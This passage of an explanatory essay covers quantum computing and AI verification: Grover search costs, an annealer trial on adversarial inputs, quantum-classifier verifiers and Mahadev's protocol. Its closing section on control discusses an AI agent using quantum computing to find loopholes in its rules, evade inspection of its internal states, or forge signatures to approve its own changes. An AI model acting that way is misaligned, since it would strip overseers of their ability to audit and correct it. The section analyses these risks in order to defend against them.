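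By a rough estimate, a quantum computer would take about 700 years to search 2<sup>60</sup> inputs to a network with 13,000 parameters, like those used for aircraft collision avoidance. This assumes that multiplying by each parameter takes 100 Toffoli gates, so that each round takes about 2.6 million gates, and that the computer performs one reliable gate every 10 microseconds, so that a round lasts 26 seconds. A single modern graphics processor can evaluate such a network roughly a billion times a second, so it would try every input in about 37 years. The quantum computer would match it only when the search reached about 4 × 10<sup>20</sup> inputs, which would take either machine some 13,000 years.

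A quantum computer that performed a thousand gates at once would cut the 700 years to about eight months. But it would have to be much larger, and a thousand graphics processors would finish in two weeks. Splitting a search among a thousand ordinary computers makes it a thousand times faster, while splitting Grover's search among a thousand quantum computers makes it only about 32 times faster.

The gates have to be slow because qubits are unreliable. The search above uses about 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> gates, and a typical physical gate fails perhaps once in a thousand uses. Error correction stores each qubit of the program in many physical qubits and checks them continually, which takes space and time. Ryan Babbush and colleagues at Google concluded in 2021 that, because of this overhead, quadratic speed-ups would not give early error-corrected computers an advantage unless error correction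 improved greatly. *Quantum Deep Learning Still Needs a Quantum Leap* reaches a similar conclusion about using Grover's search to choose a network's training settings. It estimates that an advantage would require about 10<sup>24</sup> candidate settings, while the largest such search its authors knew of had tried several hundred.

Hardware is still far from what such a search needs. In December 2024, a Google team announced an error-corrected qubit, made from 101 physical qubits, that had an error about once every 700 rounds of correction. *Robustness Verification of Binary Neural Networks* (Singh, Saeedi and Zhang, 2026) still describes a large-scale advantage from error-corrected quantum computers as an open challenge.

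### A trial on a quantum annealer

Singh and colleagues tried a different kind of machine, a quantum annealer made by D-Wave. Like Kieu's procedure for polynomial equations, it slowly changes a system so that it tends to end in a low-energy state. The problems here are finite, so no one is claiming to decide anything undecidable.

One method searches for bad inputs to binary networks, in which every weight and signal takes one of two values. It turns the search into an energy function of many bits. The energy goes up by 1 for each pixel that changes, and also whenever the bits break one of the network's rules. For example, if bits a and b have to be equal, the expression a + b − 2ab is 0 when they are and 1 when they aren't. An arrangement of bits that breaks no rules describes a small change to the image that makes the network misclassify it.

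The test on hardware used a network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, with three hidden layers of three units, and allowed up to 15 pixels to change. This gave 113 variables and 1,273 constraints:

| Solver | Constraints satisfied | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| D-Wave quantum annealer | 356 | 0.72 |
| Fujitsu Digital Annealer | 1,273 | 0.37 |
| Simulated annealing | 1,273 | 3.56 |
| Gurobi, a commercial optimiser | 1,273 | 61.45 |

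The quantum annealer was the only one that failed, even though it took 5,000 samples. It failed partly because each of its qubits connects to only a few others, while the problem links nearly all its variables. Singh and colleagues report that Fujitsu's chip was about 168 times faster than Gurobi, but that chip is a digital device that uses no quantum effects. They expect better-connected and less noisy annealers to narrow the gap.

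They also tested larger networks on ordinary computers, with up to 2,235 variables and about a million constraints. One classical solver satisfied every constraint each time. But these networks had only seven hidden units and classified between 41 and 66 per cent of digits correctly, and every success meant finding a bad input. These solvers can't show that no bad input exists, because a failed search may have missed one. The method can therefore show that a network is fragile, but certifying that it is robust would need a solver that proves its answer is the best possible.

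### When the AI itself runs on a quantum computer

Conversely, an ordinary computer might have to check an AI that runs on a quantum computer. The AI's behaviour is still Turing-computable, but simulating the AI may be impractical if it uses many qubits.

Researchers have already built verifiers for small quantum classifiers, which are circuits that take a quantum state and assign it a label. Quantum physics guarantees that a small change to the state changes the label probabilities only slightly. We can define the distance between two states as the largest difference any measurement could show in the probability of an outcome. A classifier is a kind of measurement, so if two states are at distance 0.1, the probability of any label differs by at most 0.1 between them. If a classifier labels a state "cat" with probability 0.7 and "dog" with probability 0.3, no change smaller than 0.2 can make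 "dog" the likelier label. How much a change to an ordinary photograph matters also depends on how the photograph was converted into a quantum state.

*VeriQR* (2024) describes a tool that checks such classifiers in two ways. The local check looks for any state within a given distance of a test example that gets a different label. The tool combines an exact method with a quicker approximation because the description of a noisy quantum system grows very fast, reaching 4<sup>20</sup> numbers, about a trillion, for 20 qubits. Developers can use any failures it finds to retrain the classifier. The global check looks for a limit on how much a given change in the input can change the output, whatever the starting state. If the classifier exceeds the permitted limit, the tool returns a pair of states from which one can generate infinitely many violations.

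*VeriQR* can also include simulated noise, so that the result applies to the classifier as it would run on real hardware. More recently, *Formal Verification of Variational Quantum Circuits* (2025) covers circuits with adjustable gates that a classical computer tunes during training. *Verifying Adversarial Robustness in Quantum Machine Learning* (2026) covers both theory and tests on physical devices. All of this work concerns robustness to small changes, the same narrow property that dominates the classical competition.

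### Checking a quantum computer's work

Urmila Mahadev's *Classical Verification of Quantum Computations* (2018) gives a protocol that lets an ordinary computer, the verifier, check the work of a single untrusted quantum computer. The verifier can check that the quantum computer ran the right program even if nobody can simulate it.

The quantum computer first prepares a state that records every stage of the computation. The verifier could test this record by choosing, for each qubit, either an ordinary measurement or a Hadamard gate followed by a measurement. But it has no quantum equipment, so it has to ask the quantum computer to do the measuring. A dishonest computer that knew which measurements to expect could invent results to match. Mahadev used cryptography to hide the choice:

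1. For each qubit, the verifier sends a function of one of two types. Functions of one type give every input its own output, while those of the other type give the same output for pairs of inputs, one starting with 0 and one with 1. Only someone with the verifier's secret key can tell the types apart.
2. The quantum computer applies the function to its qubit and some extra qubits, measures the output and reports it. With the first type, the output fixes the qubit's value. With the second, the qubit stays in a superposition of 0 and 1.
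3. The verifier then chooses at random between two requests. It may ask for an input that produces the reported output, which it can check directly. Or it may ask the computer to apply Hadamard gates, measure the qubits and report the results.
4. In the second case, the verifier uses its key to work out the result of the measurement it wanted for each qubit, and checks those results against what a correct record would give.

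A quantum computer that gives a wrong answer will fail some of these tests, and repeating them makes the chance of accepting a wrong answer as small as we like. The guarantee assumes that quantum computers can't efficiently solve a problem called learning with errors, on which the hidden functions are based. Cryptographers believe this, but nobody has proved it.

Mahadev's protocol certifies that a particular circuit, given a particular input, produces a particular answer. Suppose a quantum AI controls a car's brakes and decides to release them after processing a camera image. The protocol could confirm that the AI's program gives that answer for that image. It would certify that answer whether or not releasing the brakes was safe, and it couldn't show what the program would do with the next image.

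The protocol could still support a safety check. If someone wrote the search for bad inputs as a quantum program, an ordinary computer could use the protocol to confirm that the quantum computer had run the search correctly. But the verifier's own work grows with the length of the computation it checks, so the protocol wouldn't make an impossibly long search feasible.

### Is there a new control problem?

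Some writers think quantum AI will be harder to control for reasons specific to it. *Quantum Event Horizon*, an opinion post on the European Commission's Futurium website, predicts that AI agents will become quantum-AI agents within three to five years. It argues that looking inside such an agent would disturb it, that its internal states could be too complex to audit, and that it might use quantum computing to find loopholes in its rules.

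Methods that study an AI by reading its internal activity would be much less effective on the quantum parts of a system. Researchers can record every intermediate value in an ordinary neural network without changing the result. If they measure a quantum computer in the middle of a calculation, they get one string of bits and may ruin the calculation. They can run it again and measure at the same point to get another sample, but reconstructing the full state of many qubits takes an impractical number of runs.

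But the agent's program is still ordinary text that people can read, and they can still record, filter or block its actions. A hybrid agent would also probably do most of its work on ordinary hardware, since quantum computers offer large speed-ups only on particular problems. Futurium proposes an emergency switch that would make an agent's quantum processor lose its quantum behaviour. Qubits lose this behaviour on their own unless engineers work hard to prevent it, so turning off the error correction would be enough. The switch wouldn't stop the agent's ordinary software from running.

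How much a quantum computer would help an AI find loopholes depends on the kind of search. If the AI had to test possibilities without any clues, Grover's algorithm would let it cover up to 2<sup>80</sup> of them in the number of steps an ordinary computer would take to test 2<sup>40</sup>. The search would take the same time only if each step were as fast as on an ordinary computer, which is unlikely for the foreseeable future. Cryptography is a more definite concern. A large quantum computer running Shor's algorithm could forge the digital signatures that many systems use to confirm who issued a command or a software update, so an AI with access to one could approve its own changes. Engineers can prevent this by switching to existing signature schemes designed to resist quantum attack, and they need to do so whether the attacker is an AI or a person.
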